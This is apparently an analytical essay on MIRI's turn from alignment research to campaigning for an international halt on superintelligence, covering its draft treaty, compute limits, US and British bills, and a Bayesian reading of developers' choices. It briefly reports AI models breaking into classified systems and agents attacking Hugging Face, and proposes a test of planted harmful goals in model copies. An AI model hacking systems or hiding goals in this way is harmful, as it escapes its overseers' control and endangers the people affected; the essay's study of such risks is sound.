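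Reviewers disagreed sharply about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual, while David Shariatmadari wrote in the Guardian that it "is as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow". MIRI said the book was available in seven other languages by mid-2026 and that it expected a Mandarin edition later that year. That edition may matter more than the other translations, since no halt would work without China.

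MIRI's communications team grew from 5 people to 13 by March 2026, according to its newsletter (MIRI, 2026). The team's writers and analysts then started AI StopWatch, which publishes news and commentary about AI every day. It covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, in the hope that readers who come for ordinary news will take more interest in the risk of extinction. Yudkowsky's and Soares's interviews have reached millions of viewers. In 2026, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson hosted a public debate with Soares and five other panellists, and closed it by declaring his support for a treaty banning superintelligence.

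MIRI also talks to officials directly. In late November 2025 Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and around the same time Aaron Scher of the technical governance team spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about how to verify an AI agreement. Several members of the US Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. They may have been saying so out of politeness, and MIRI wrote that it remained to be seen how much of this would turn into action.

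There is much less evidence about whether the campaign changes minds. After Soares gave a talk about the book at Harvard, MIRI wrote in its newsletter that the talk had "made waves", citing a survey of people's views on extinction risk before and after the event, but gave no figures. The Existential Risk Observatory was about as vague about the TIME article, saying that the numbers were good. Even a large shift at Harvard would be hard to interpret, because people who attend a book talk are more interested in its subject than most voters, and the opinions they report straight afterwards may not last. A better test would be to survey them again months later and compare them with similar people who did not attend.

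One MIRI employee has described its method as trying many unusual projects that each have a small chance of working, and considers the book a clear success. When a reader asked how MIRI could tell which projects had succeeded, the employee admitted that it was hard to draw lessons that would help an outsider judge the next one. This makes MIRI's influence hard to measure, though the method may be a sensible way to look for long shots. Money is not MIRI's main constraint for now. Even before the large gifts of early 2026, it expected to spend about $8 million that year, including $3.2 million on outreach.

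### Four responses to advanced AI

MIRI's technical governance team compared a halt with its alternatives in May 2025. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four ways in which the world might respond to advanced AI, and list about 400 questions that researchers would need to answer. (This is Peter Barnett, one of the team's first two members, and not the critic of the book with the same surname.)

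In the first scenario, Light-Touch, companies develop AI with little government interference, much as they do now. Barnett and Scher don't expect this to last, because governments will step in once AI becomes important to their armies and economies. They also expect somebody to release a very capable model openly, after which anyone could use it to help make a biological weapon. They doubt that heavy investment in defensive technology would counter this threat, as some people hope, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

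In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development everywhere. The project would have to do seven difficult things:

- stay ahead of other countries
- keep its technology away from terrorists
- avoid a war
- overcome any limits in hardware or software
- align its systems
- turn its lead into a decisive advantage
- prevent anyone from using the project to seize power at home

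Barnett and Scher put no probabilities on these. But if each had an independent 80 percent chance of success, the whole project would succeed about 21 percent of the time.

In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to damage them. The idea resembles "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. A project's computer security must be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to monitor the project and, if necessary, wreck it. That balance is easier to keep while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips in one place. If developers came to need far fewer chips, rivals could no longer be sure of finding the project.

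The last scenario is the one MIRI wants. Countries build an off switch and eventually use it to halt frontier AI until researchers can justify going on, which could take decades. Barnett and Scher rated how much of each danger would remain:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
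| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a permanent dictatorship. Barnett and Scher conclude that every scenario except the halt carries an unacceptable risk.

The comparison is a little unfair to the alternatives, because the ratings for a halt assume that it works, and Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" separately as a disadvantage. A government can only attempt a halt, and a failed attempt might leave several countries running secret national projects, each suspecting the others. A proper comparison would weigh the low risks of a successful halt against the chance of that outcome. This objection applies less to building an off switch, which has other uses even if no halt follows.

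### The draft agreement

In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published an example of the agreement it has in mind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. According to MIRI, the agreement centres on limiting the scale of AI training and restricting certain AI research. It is meant to show that governments could enact a global halt if they wanted one.

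The agreement expresses its training limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs during a training run. The total depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. If a modern AI chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 such chips running for 29 days perform about 10²⁵ operations. A bill now before the US Congress would set this as the threshold for treating a system as advanced.

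A limit on the size of training runs has an advantage over a rule about what a model can do, because inspectors can work out a run's size before it starts but can test a model only once it exists. If MIRI is right about the first critical try, that test may come too late.

Somebody would have to check that countries keep to the limit. The team's work on verification aims to track where AI chips are, make sure that nobody is using them for large-scale training, and evaluate what existing models can do. Tracking the chips mostly requires record-keeping and inspection, much like the chip registry Bourgon proposed to the Senate.

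The second aim is harder because the same chips that train a model also run it for customers. The team has studied several ways to separate these uses. One is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Chips training a large model must share results constantly, while chips answering users' questions can work mostly in small groups, so a slow connection blocks training but interferes less with answering questions. Another method uses trusted execution environments, protected parts of a processor that can prove which program they ran without revealing the data. A company could then show an inspector that it was not training a model without disclosing its secrets.

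A determined cheater could split a training run among many small sites connected over the internet, so that no single site looked suspicious. In April 2026, the team published a study of how to detect this. It has also answered the more general objections that member countries would run covert projects and that countries outside the agreement would keep developing AI. It compares the members to a defensive military coalition, which acts together against a threat even if some countries never join.

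Limits on training also don't restrict how a finished model is used. Developers can often get better answers from a model by letting it compute for longer on each question, so a country could respect the training limit and still gain dangerous abilities by using an old model more heavily. The team was studying this problem in August 2026, which suggests that its agreement would need regular revision.

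The restrictions on research are the weakest part of the agreement. Inspectors can count chips, but a better training method is harder to detect because it may begin as a few lines of mathematics in a notebook. Governments could forbid companies to fund or publish such work, and they could reward people who report violations, but these measures would not reliably catch a small group that kept quiet. The agreement has to restrict research anyway, because better methods make every limit on computing power less effective.

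### How long a limit on computing power would hold

The technical governance team produced one of the findings that are most awkward for its own proposal. In December 2025 it published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in how much computation a developer needs to match what another developer has already achieved. An older and more common estimate is a factor of about three each year, but the team's analysis suggests a factor of between 16 and 60.

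The difference between these rates compounds. Under a fixed limit on computing power, after five years of improvement at three times a year, the same number of operations would do the work of 243 times as many today, and at 16 times a year, about a million times as many. The table below applies several rates to a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today. It shows how long a single chip of the kind described above would need for the same job five years from now, compared with about 790 years today.

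| Yearly gain | Gain after five years | Operations then needed | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 7.6× | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 104 years |
| 3× | 243× | 4.1 × 10²² | 3.3 years |
| 16× | About 1 million× | 9.5 × 10¹⁸ | 6.6 hours |
| 60× | About 780 million× | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 32 seconds |

If the computing power needed to train a given AI model falls to a third each year, a country could break a halt after five years by training a banned model on a hundred chips in twelve days. This would be hard to detect, but a strict inspection system might catch it. If the requirement falls to a sixteenth each year, anyone with one chip could train the same model overnight by then, and no inspector could prevent that.

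The last row is hardly believable, which is a good reason to doubt that such rates can continue for five years. Nobody can keep removing waste from a process indefinitely. Catch-up progress also measures how cheaply developers can copy a known result, which is easier than discovering one because they can train on a stronger model's answers and already know that the goal is attainable. A cheater building the first superintelligence would have to go beyond anything anyone had done, so the catch-up rate is weak evidence of how fast that would become cheaper. It is better evidence of how quickly today's most dangerous abilities, such as hacking at the level of Anthropic's Mythos, would spread during a halt.

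MIRI's defenders can also reply that a halt would slow this progress. Developers usually find better methods by running many experiments on large clusters, which the agreement would limit. Companies would stop paying thousands of researchers to look for them, and if nobody was training stronger models, there would be none to copy. If all this cut the rate of progress to 1.5 times a year, a training run at the limit would be only 7.6 times as effective after five years, and governments could easily make up for that by lowering the limit.

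This reply is sound, but it makes the whole agreement depend on the agreement's weakest part. Restrictions on training would slow research only somewhat if people could still use existing AI systems for that research, as the companies increasingly do. MIRI also wants the halt to last for decades. Even if a given amount of computing became only 1.5 times as useful each year, it would be about 25,000 times as useful after 25 years.

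Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold. A limit that at first affects a few companies would eventually reach universities and then ordinary owners of powerful computers. The halt would need more inspectors each year and become more intrusive, even if nobody tried to break it. The calculation suggests that a halt enforced by limiting computing power could probably last several years, but might not last long enough for a generation of enhanced researchers to grow up.

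### The bills in Britain and the United States

Calls for a ban drew much wider support in October 2025, when scientists, politicians and religious leaders signed a statement against developing superintelligence. The signatories included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; and Bannon. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* describes the statement as a demand to stop until there is a scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and strong public support for it. Bourgon had proposed the first condition to the Senate in 2023.

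Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, wants Britain to lead an international moratorium. He argues that countries racing to build superintelligence would endanger their own security, since they might lose control of the armed forces they were trying to strengthen. On 8 September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence at home and require the government to champion a worldwide ban. It has support from several parties, and Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, calls it the first bill of its kind in the world. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law unless the government adopts them. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, linked the efforts in Britain and the United States to growing fears that powerful systems are escaping human control.

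The American bill has more detail and a more prominent sponsor. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held an online forum on the existential threat of AI and complained that there had been "no serious discussion" of it in the Senate. On 23 September he introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day.

The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The pause would last until a new federal department had enough staff and had written its rules. During the pause, according to The Standard's *Democrat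 calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, and companies could not deploy those they had not yet released.

Individuals who violate the bill would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the existing punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and a company could lose its right to exist. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and to using tools such as export controls against superintelligence abroad.

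The bill mostly matches MIRI's proposal, but its ban is stricter and its pause is looser. The ban is permanent, while MIRI thinks it would be tragic never to build smarter-than-human AI. The pause would let companies resume advanced work once the department had approved it. They could then build stronger systems up to the limit of what the law calls superintelligence, and MIRI doubts that anyone knows where that limit is. The secretary in charge of the department would adjust the threshold of 10²⁵ operations each year, which is sensible, but at the team's lowest estimate of catch-up progress, developers could gain a factor of 16 between adjustments.

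The definition may be hard to enforce in court. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that computers have exceeded people at particular tasks for decades, so regulators would have to decide when a system had become too good at too many of them. A company could argue for years about the meaning of "a broad range", but it couldn't easily dispute how many operations it used.

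Several employees of AI companies endorsed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Cappelletti thought the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to pass much weaker rules.

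The odds have since improved a little. Democrats won both chambers in November. On 2 December Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a speech on the Senate floor. The speech had no legal effect, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). The bill had not moved since September, but Sanders plans to bring it back in January. Representative Yassamin Ansari, another sponsor, wants it at the top of her party's agenda from the first day.

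A Democratic majority can hold hearings and call chief executives to testify, and Sanders will lead a Senate committee. But the majority can't enact this bill alone, because President Trump could veto it and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Many Democrats may not support the bill, since Sanders and Casar belong to the party's progressive wing. It is very unlikely to become law while Trump opposes it, though it gives later politicians a text to start from.

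### Trump and China

Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, even those from Amodei, Altman and Musk. According to The Standard, his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, though it includes measures to address national security risks.

Yet his administration has shown that it can stop a model when it wants to. In Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti writes that after Mythos broke into classified American systems within hours, the administration set up voluntary reviews of new models. It later used export controls to keep foreigners from using Mythos and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to disable both. The controls were a crude and temporary way to shut models off, and the government used them for national security reasons that have little to do with alignment. They still weaken the claim that the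 US government would never interfere with a leading company's products. Vice President Vance has also told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop."

The United States and China have moved further on AI diplomacy than many people expected. After a summit in September, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) uses the White House's name for the talks. That name is easy to misunderstand, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and says "super intelligence" for all of it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese version of the announcement, which calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The talks cover the risks and benefits of AI in general, and neither government has proposed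 a limit on superintelligence in MIRI's sense of the word.

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about their differences. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

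MIRI thinks that China may be more willing to agree to a halt than Americans assume. It has collected statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures in a memo, most recently updated in October, and says that China has signalled its willingness to work on global AI governance since at least 2017. Such statements are easy to make, and a country that is behind in a race has an obvious reason to propose that everyone slow down. But a shared method for testing models and a warning channel would be small parts of an off switch, even if neither government thinks of them that way, because later inspectors could use the method and officials on both sides would have somebody to call.

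### How much of this is MIRI's doing

In 2023, reporters at the White House laughed when one of them read out Yudkowsky's prediction. Three years later, a senator had written a ban on superintelligence into a bill. MIRI probably deserves some of the credit, because it openly called for a halt when hardly anyone else would.

But other causes explain the timing better. The bills came within weeks of the news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Sobel introduced his on the day Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, had already spent months sharing a draft bill with members of both American parties. The October 2025 statement had many well-known supporters who reached their views in different ways. Sanders also has many concerns besides extinction. In 2025 his office published a report warning that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, and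 he wants a few companies to hold less power.

Polls show the same mixture of concerns. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In a Gallup poll, 70 percent opposed building AI data centres in their area, and in November voters passed 46 of 47 measures to restrict them. Voters who oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills would help elect politicians who want to restrain the industry, but they might lose interest in a halt once the companies built elsewhere.

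MIRI's most distinctive contribution since 2025 may be its technical work, which few voters will read. It has published a draft agreement and studied how countries might cheat on it, which far fewer groups have done than have demanded a ban. If a crisis made Trump and Xi want a deal, their officials would need such a document quickly. MIRI's work would then be useful even if its public campaign had changed nothing, but this benefit depends on a crisis happening and on people surviving it.

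### The case against a ban

Critics reject a ban for several reasons. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, argues that the danger is a familiar science fiction story that no realistic understanding of the technology supports. It also calls the proposed remedies unrealistic and ineffectual. Another critic, the policy analyst Dean Ball, was due to debate Bourgon at Yale in 2026, but travel delays kept him away.

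The essay's main argument is that a ban could lead to more deaths than it prevents if it stops people from developing useful AI tools. People could use AI to design a deadly virus, but they could also use it to develop the vaccine, or even a universal vaccine against every such threat. AI might also help them deflect an asteroid or cope with climate change. Instead of a ban, the essay proposes that governments set clear standards and have independent experts test and approve the most powerful systems.

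Miotti and MIRI can easily answer part of the objection that a halt would delay AI's benefits. ControlAI's draft bill would leave other kinds of AI alone, and Soares wants specialised research on cancer to continue. A vaccine programme doesn't obviously need a system that outperforms people at nearly everything. Their answer is weaker for general-purpose models below that level, which already help researchers in many fields and which a real halt would also freeze. Barnett and Scher acknowledge slower benefits as one disadvantage of a halt.

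The examples also assume that people will control the systems that make the vaccines, which MIRI denies. If MIRI is right, a ban gives up nothing, because the benefits of superintelligence would never arrive. If alignment is manageable, a ban of several decades might lead to millions of deaths that better medicine would have prevented. The two sides therefore disagree about what a ban would give up mostly because they disagree about alignment.

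Another objection is that a ban would concentrate power. Inspectors would need access to every large data centre, and some authority would have to decide which research was legal. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of harmful lock-in under a halt as "mid", no better than for the present course. The worry is more serious because the threshold would have to be lowered each year, bringing more and more people under supervision. Supporters of a halt can fairly say that the world already accepts inspectors in nuclear plants, but uranium enrichment plants do not shrink rapidly, so inspecting them does not create the same need to keep widening supervision.

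The most common objection in Washington is that if the United States stops and China does not, Americans lose their lead and the danger remains. This is a good argument against a pause by one country, and it applies to the Sanders–Casar bill, whose pause would begin before any other government had agreed to anything. MIRI's proposal would require every country to stop, but whether that answers the objection in practice depends on how strongly each government would be tempted to cheat.

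How tempted a government would be to break a halt agreement depends on what its leaders believe. Suppose that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world if alignment works and will die with everyone else if it fails. A president who puts the chance of failure at 95 percent has little reason to build it in secret, even without inspections. One who puts it at 5 percent has a strong reason, and a stronger one if he suspects that his rival has already started. An agreement could survive fairly poor verification if both leaders thought failure very likely, but if both thought it unlikely, they would need nearly perfect verification, which fast algorithmic progress might make impossible.

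MIRI's effort to persuade people is therefore useful, because leaders who accept its diagnosis are more likely to sign a treaty and less likely to cheat on it. A treaty that governments signed mainly to protect jobs or please voters would be fragile. Neither Trump nor Bessent has spoken as if he accepts MIRI's diagnosis. Both expect to go on competing with China over AI while the two countries warn each other about accidents.

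## What MIRI's decision tells others about how hard alignment is

Most of the politicians who would have to agree to a halt can't judge the technical arguments about alignment themselves. They can look at what the experts do instead, but MIRI gave up most of its research and asked for a halt, while the developers, who know today's models best, kept building stronger ones. How much an outsider can learn from either choice depends on the reasons for it.

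### Why the developers have not followed MIRI

The simplest explanation is that the developers think alignment is easier than MIRI does. Amodei expects one or two extra years to help a great deal, while MIRI thinks the work could take generations. Holden Karnofsky, who answered Yudkowsky's "dignity" post in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that he does not picture the situation as a "logistic success curve", on which people will almost certainly fail unless they adopt far better safety measures than anyone is planning.

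A safety project that doubles humanity's odds of survival is worth one bit on Yudkowsky's scale of dignity. It would raise a 50 percent chance of survival to 67 percent, but a 1 percent chance only to about 2 percent, because the chance of survival plotted against bits is a logistic curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Someone who believes the chance is 50 percent has a good reason to stay at a company and keep adding safeguards, while someone who believes it is 1 percent will look for something much bigger, such as a halt.

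Not everyone inside the companies shares Amodei's hopes. Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Staff opinions are also a biased sample, because researchers who come to think their company is gambling with people's lives can leave, as Coxon did.

Developers' promises to change course are vague partly because of a real scientific problem. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky writes that the company switched on stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Deciding that alignment is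 too hard would be even more difficult, because nobody can run a trial on a superintelligence.

But MIRI had no precise trigger either, and it still changed course. An organisation that wants to carry on can do so under a vague promise, but the vagueness doesn't explain why it wants to.

Who does the judging matters more. Anthropic requires the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to have no financial interest in the company. The chief executive, who approves those reports, could not meet that standard. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the document that the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. He concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic through a special class of share, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

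In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky is unusually frank about how such an arrangement can distort people's judgement. Under the old policy, he writes, staff would constantly have had to argue that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards were good enough, because the alternative was a pause that he thought would be dire for Anthropic and for the world. He concluded that the company should remove the automatic consequences so that its staff could describe the risks honestly, but one could equally conclude that someone other than its staff should make these judgements.

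Anthropic told investors in its S-1 filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also described contracts that only make sense if it keeps selling models that customers prefer to its rivals'. It agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power, or about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, 2026). Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, so $3.1 billion is more than half of its average monthly revenue in that quarter.

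Estimates of the total are much larger. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $475 billion over the next decade, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel, while Mowshowitz estimates roughly $800 billion. He adds that Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models build better models, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. David Hsu of the Wharton School, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, objected that Anthropic wants investors to pay for increasingly independent AI while admitting that its safety work may not keep up.

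All this gives the company a strong motive to stay at the frontier, but it doesn't prove that money determined any of its decisions. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals. GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections when it dropped its pledge to pause, whereas a company that only wanted to save money might have. A pause of several months would not ruin Anthropic either. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand, enough to pay the SpaceXAI bill for about three and a half years, and it could keep selling its existing models. Leaving the frontier for good would be a greater financial threat, because customers would gradually move to better models while the bills continued.

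Developers stress that one company's exit would not stop the rest. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Karnofsky thinks some companies just behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity. He expects Anthropic would look deluded if it stopped today and tried to raise the alarm. He thinks a proposal to slow down is often more credible from whoever is winning, since the leader can make it without seeming desperate.

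MIRI agrees that a single AI developer gains little time by stopping alone. MIRI did not face this problem when it stopped its own alignment research, because that put no competitor ahead.

A company that won't stop alone because of competition can still ask governments to stop everyone. One reader of Karnofsky's post wrote that if incentives were forcing Anthropic to abandon things that were good for human survival, it should be "screaming from the rooftops". About half a year later, Amodei asked for a slower pace but said explicitly that he was not calling for a halt to training. A company that privately agreed with MIRI and kept going only because of its rivals would probably have asked for much more.

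The best explanation is that developers keep going because they expect others to carry on if they stop alone, and haven't asked for a halt because they think alignment is manageable. Revenue makes both beliefs comfortable to hold, and outsiders have no good way to tell how many believers would change their minds if they had nothing to lose.

### What it cost MIRI to change its mind

MIRI had much less money at stake than AI developers do, but it gave up a larger part of its identity. According to MIRI (2024), technical research had been its focus for most of its 24 years. Some researchers left after the failure of 2020, and the Agent Foundations team left in 2024. One reader of that year's announcement wondered whether people MIRI had hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment would be any good at politics.

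MIRI risked losing funding when it made the decision. In December 2020 it held no formal fundraiser and said it would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid. The same post announced a new grant of $563,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so admitting failure did not scare off every donor. Four years later MIRI still did not know whether donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund advocacy, and its finances were not secure until it received large gifts in early 2026.

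Publicly admitting failure may have hurt MIRI less than it seems. MIRI belongs to a community that admires people for changing their minds, and several readers congratulated it on its humility. Bourgon wrote that if an old MIRI belief turned out to be wrong, the organisation should just ditch it and move on. Other readers trusted MIRI less after the "Death With Dignity" post. One called the post a misleading resignation to death, then apologised for the tone.

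Pessimism can also appeal to someone whose project has failed. After twenty years of work, it is easier to conclude that nobody could solve the problem in time than that you were not good enough to solve it. Soares did not use this excuse in 2020, when he wrote that MIRI might simply have carried out the research badly.

### What an outsider should infer

The failure of the 2017 programme provides little direct evidence about the methods that developers use now, because MIRI was looking for an alternative to them. But success would have provided a fallback if those methods proved impossible to align.

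MIRI had already assumed in its 2017 strategy that most approaches to general AI could not be made safe afterwards without delays of several years. When its own approach failed, its leaders therefore saw no other promising approach. They might well have despaired even if researchers elsewhere were on course to succeed.

On the other hand, MIRI had built its identity on solving alignment, which gave it a strong incentive to announce a new research agenda and ask donors for more time. It did look for another research plan for two years, but then it turned to politics. That change of mind should count as some evidence that alignment is hard.

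A calculation with invented numbers shows how much. Alignment counts as "very hard" here if researchers will not solve it before somebody builds superintelligence, unless a halt gives them more time. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that alignment is very hard, and that MIRI would make its pivot with a probability of 90 percent if it is and 70 percent if it isn't. The second figure is high because MIRI's leaders were so pessimistic to begin with.

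In 300 of 1,000 imagined worlds, alignment is very hard, and MIRI pivots in 270 of those. It also pivots in 490 of the other 700. Alignment is therefore very hard in 270 of the 760 worlds where MIRI pivots, or about 36 percent, so the outsider should raise their estimate from 30 percent to about 36.

Suppose the probability that a developer makes a similar pivot is 0.3 if alignment is very hard and 0.02 if it isn't. The first number is low because a developer has many reasons to continue whatever it learns. The second is even lower because a company would hardly ever abandon its main business over a problem it could manage. A developer would then pivot in 90 of the 300 worlds where alignment is very hard and in 14 of the 700 others, so an outsider who saw it pivot should raise their probability that alignment is very hard to 87 percent.

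| What the outsider sees | Probability if very hard | Probability if not | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI pivots | 0.9 | 0.7 | 36% |
| MIRI carries on with research | 0.1 | 0.3 | 12.5% |
| A developer pivots | 0.3 | 0.02 | 87% |
| A developer carries on | 0.7 | 0.98 | 23% |

A pivot by the developer would be strong evidence that alignment is hard, because it would be so surprising. For the same reason, the absence of a pivot lowers the outsider's estimate that alignment is hard only from 30 percent to 23. Even that drop may be too large. Karnofsky writes that companies are not planning to take the most costly precautions alone, and if a developer would pivot with probability 0.1 when alignment is hard, its decision to carry on lowers the estimate only to 28 percent.

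MIRI's case is the reverse. Its pivot was bad news about how hard alignment is, but it would have been much stronger good news if MIRI had seen the same evidence and optimistically returned to its research.

An outsider who starts at 30 percent and takes into account both MIRI's pivot and one developer's decision to carry on ends up at 28 percent. Adding more developers changes this little, because each company gives the others as a reason for continuing. Three companies that are all afraid to stop first provide hardly more evidence than one. If their three decisions were independent, they would lower 30 percent to about 14, leaving out MIRI's pivot.

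### How independent was MIRI's judgement?

The most important figure for MIRI is the 0.7 chance that it would have pivoted even if alignment were manageable. If its leaders were responding to what they found rather than to what they had always believed, this number should be lower. At 0.5, the pivot raises the probability that alignment is unmanageable from 30 percent to 44 percent. At 0.3 the probability rises to 56 percent, and at 0.1 to 79 percent.

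There is some evidence for a lower number. MIRI had already changed course once, when it stopped trying to speed up AI, and some of its researchers were less pessimistic than its leaders. But Soares and Yudkowsky had great influence on the decision, and most people who join an organisation like MIRI are already worried about AI, so an outsider should not count agreement among ten of them as ten separate opinions. A number between 0.5 and 0.7 seems reasonable, which makes the outsider's estimate 36 to 44 percent.

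Outsiders also need to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Someone who found *AGI Ruin* convincing and raised their estimate from 30 percent to 60 has already taken into account most of the reasons for MIRI's decision. The decision can add only the evidence that MIRI did not publish, which is mainly its private research on methods that nobody else is using.

Like MIRI's verdict, the calculation covers both the difficulty of alignment and the time available. If superintelligence arrives later than MIRI expected, MIRI could be right about the difficulty but wrong that the field will fail. Someone estimating only the difficulty should therefore change their estimate by less than these figures suggest.

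The same reasoning applies to what people at the companies write and say. The warning about existential risk in Anthropic's filing is weak evidence that alignment is hard, because companies that sell shares have a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong. CBS News quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on such sales, as saying that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. If Anthropic would have included the warning with probability 0.95 in a world where alignment is hard and 0.9 otherwise, the warning raises the outsider's probability that alignment is hard from 30 percent to 31. Mowshowitz even thinks the company played the danger down to sound more normal.

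An admission like Hubinger's that there is no plan is better evidence of how hard alignment is than whether a company changes direction. His admission embarrassed his employer, nobody required him to make it, and he has seen research that outsiders have not.

### How to make a promise that outsiders can learn from

A developer could make its conduct much more informative by promising to take a specific action if a specific test went badly, and by letting someone else judge the result.

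For example, outside researchers might secretly train harmful goals into ten copies of a company's newest model and mix them with ten normal copies. The company's experts would have three months to find the harmful ones. If they missed more than two, the company would stop training larger models for six months and publish what had happened.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the experts would fail this test with probability 0.6 if alignment is very hard and 0.2 if it isn't. A failure would raise the outsider's probability that alignment is very hard from 30 percent to 56, and a success would lower it to 18. The outsider would learn something either way, and could learn more each time the company built a new model. The two probabilities of failure are not further apart because the test is far from perfect. A goal that researchers have planted may be easier to find than one that arose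 by itself, and MIRI doubts that success with weak systems will carry over to stronger ones.

The company has to set the trigger before it sees the result. Otherwise it can decide afterwards that the test was too strict, or that the missed models were not dangerous. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable, though he credits it for admitting this rather than quietly breaking its old promises. A reader of Karnofsky's post made the more basic point that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. A year's notice before any change would help, because a company could not then drop a promise as soon as it became inconvenient.

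An outside judge would remove the pressure that Karnofsky describes, since the people who interpret the test would not be the ones who suffer from a bad result. Anthropic's current reviewers publish their opinions but cannot stop anything. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a Substack essay, considers five groups that might restrain such a company: its managers, its customers, the firms that supply its computing power, its public shareholders and its trust. It concludes that none of them can do so now.

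European rules partly constrain a company's decision to proceed with a model. One of Karnofsky's readers points to the EU's Code of Practice, which lets a company proceed only if the systemic risks are acceptable. But according to this reader, the company itself decides whether they are acceptable by applying its own safety framework.

The promise also has to name the action. A company that promises only to "respond appropriately" can hold a meeting and say that it has responded. A pause of a stated length is easy to check, and it gives the company a strong reason to challenge a false alarm. If the company accepts the result without challenging it, outsiders can infer that it found the evidence hard to dismiss.

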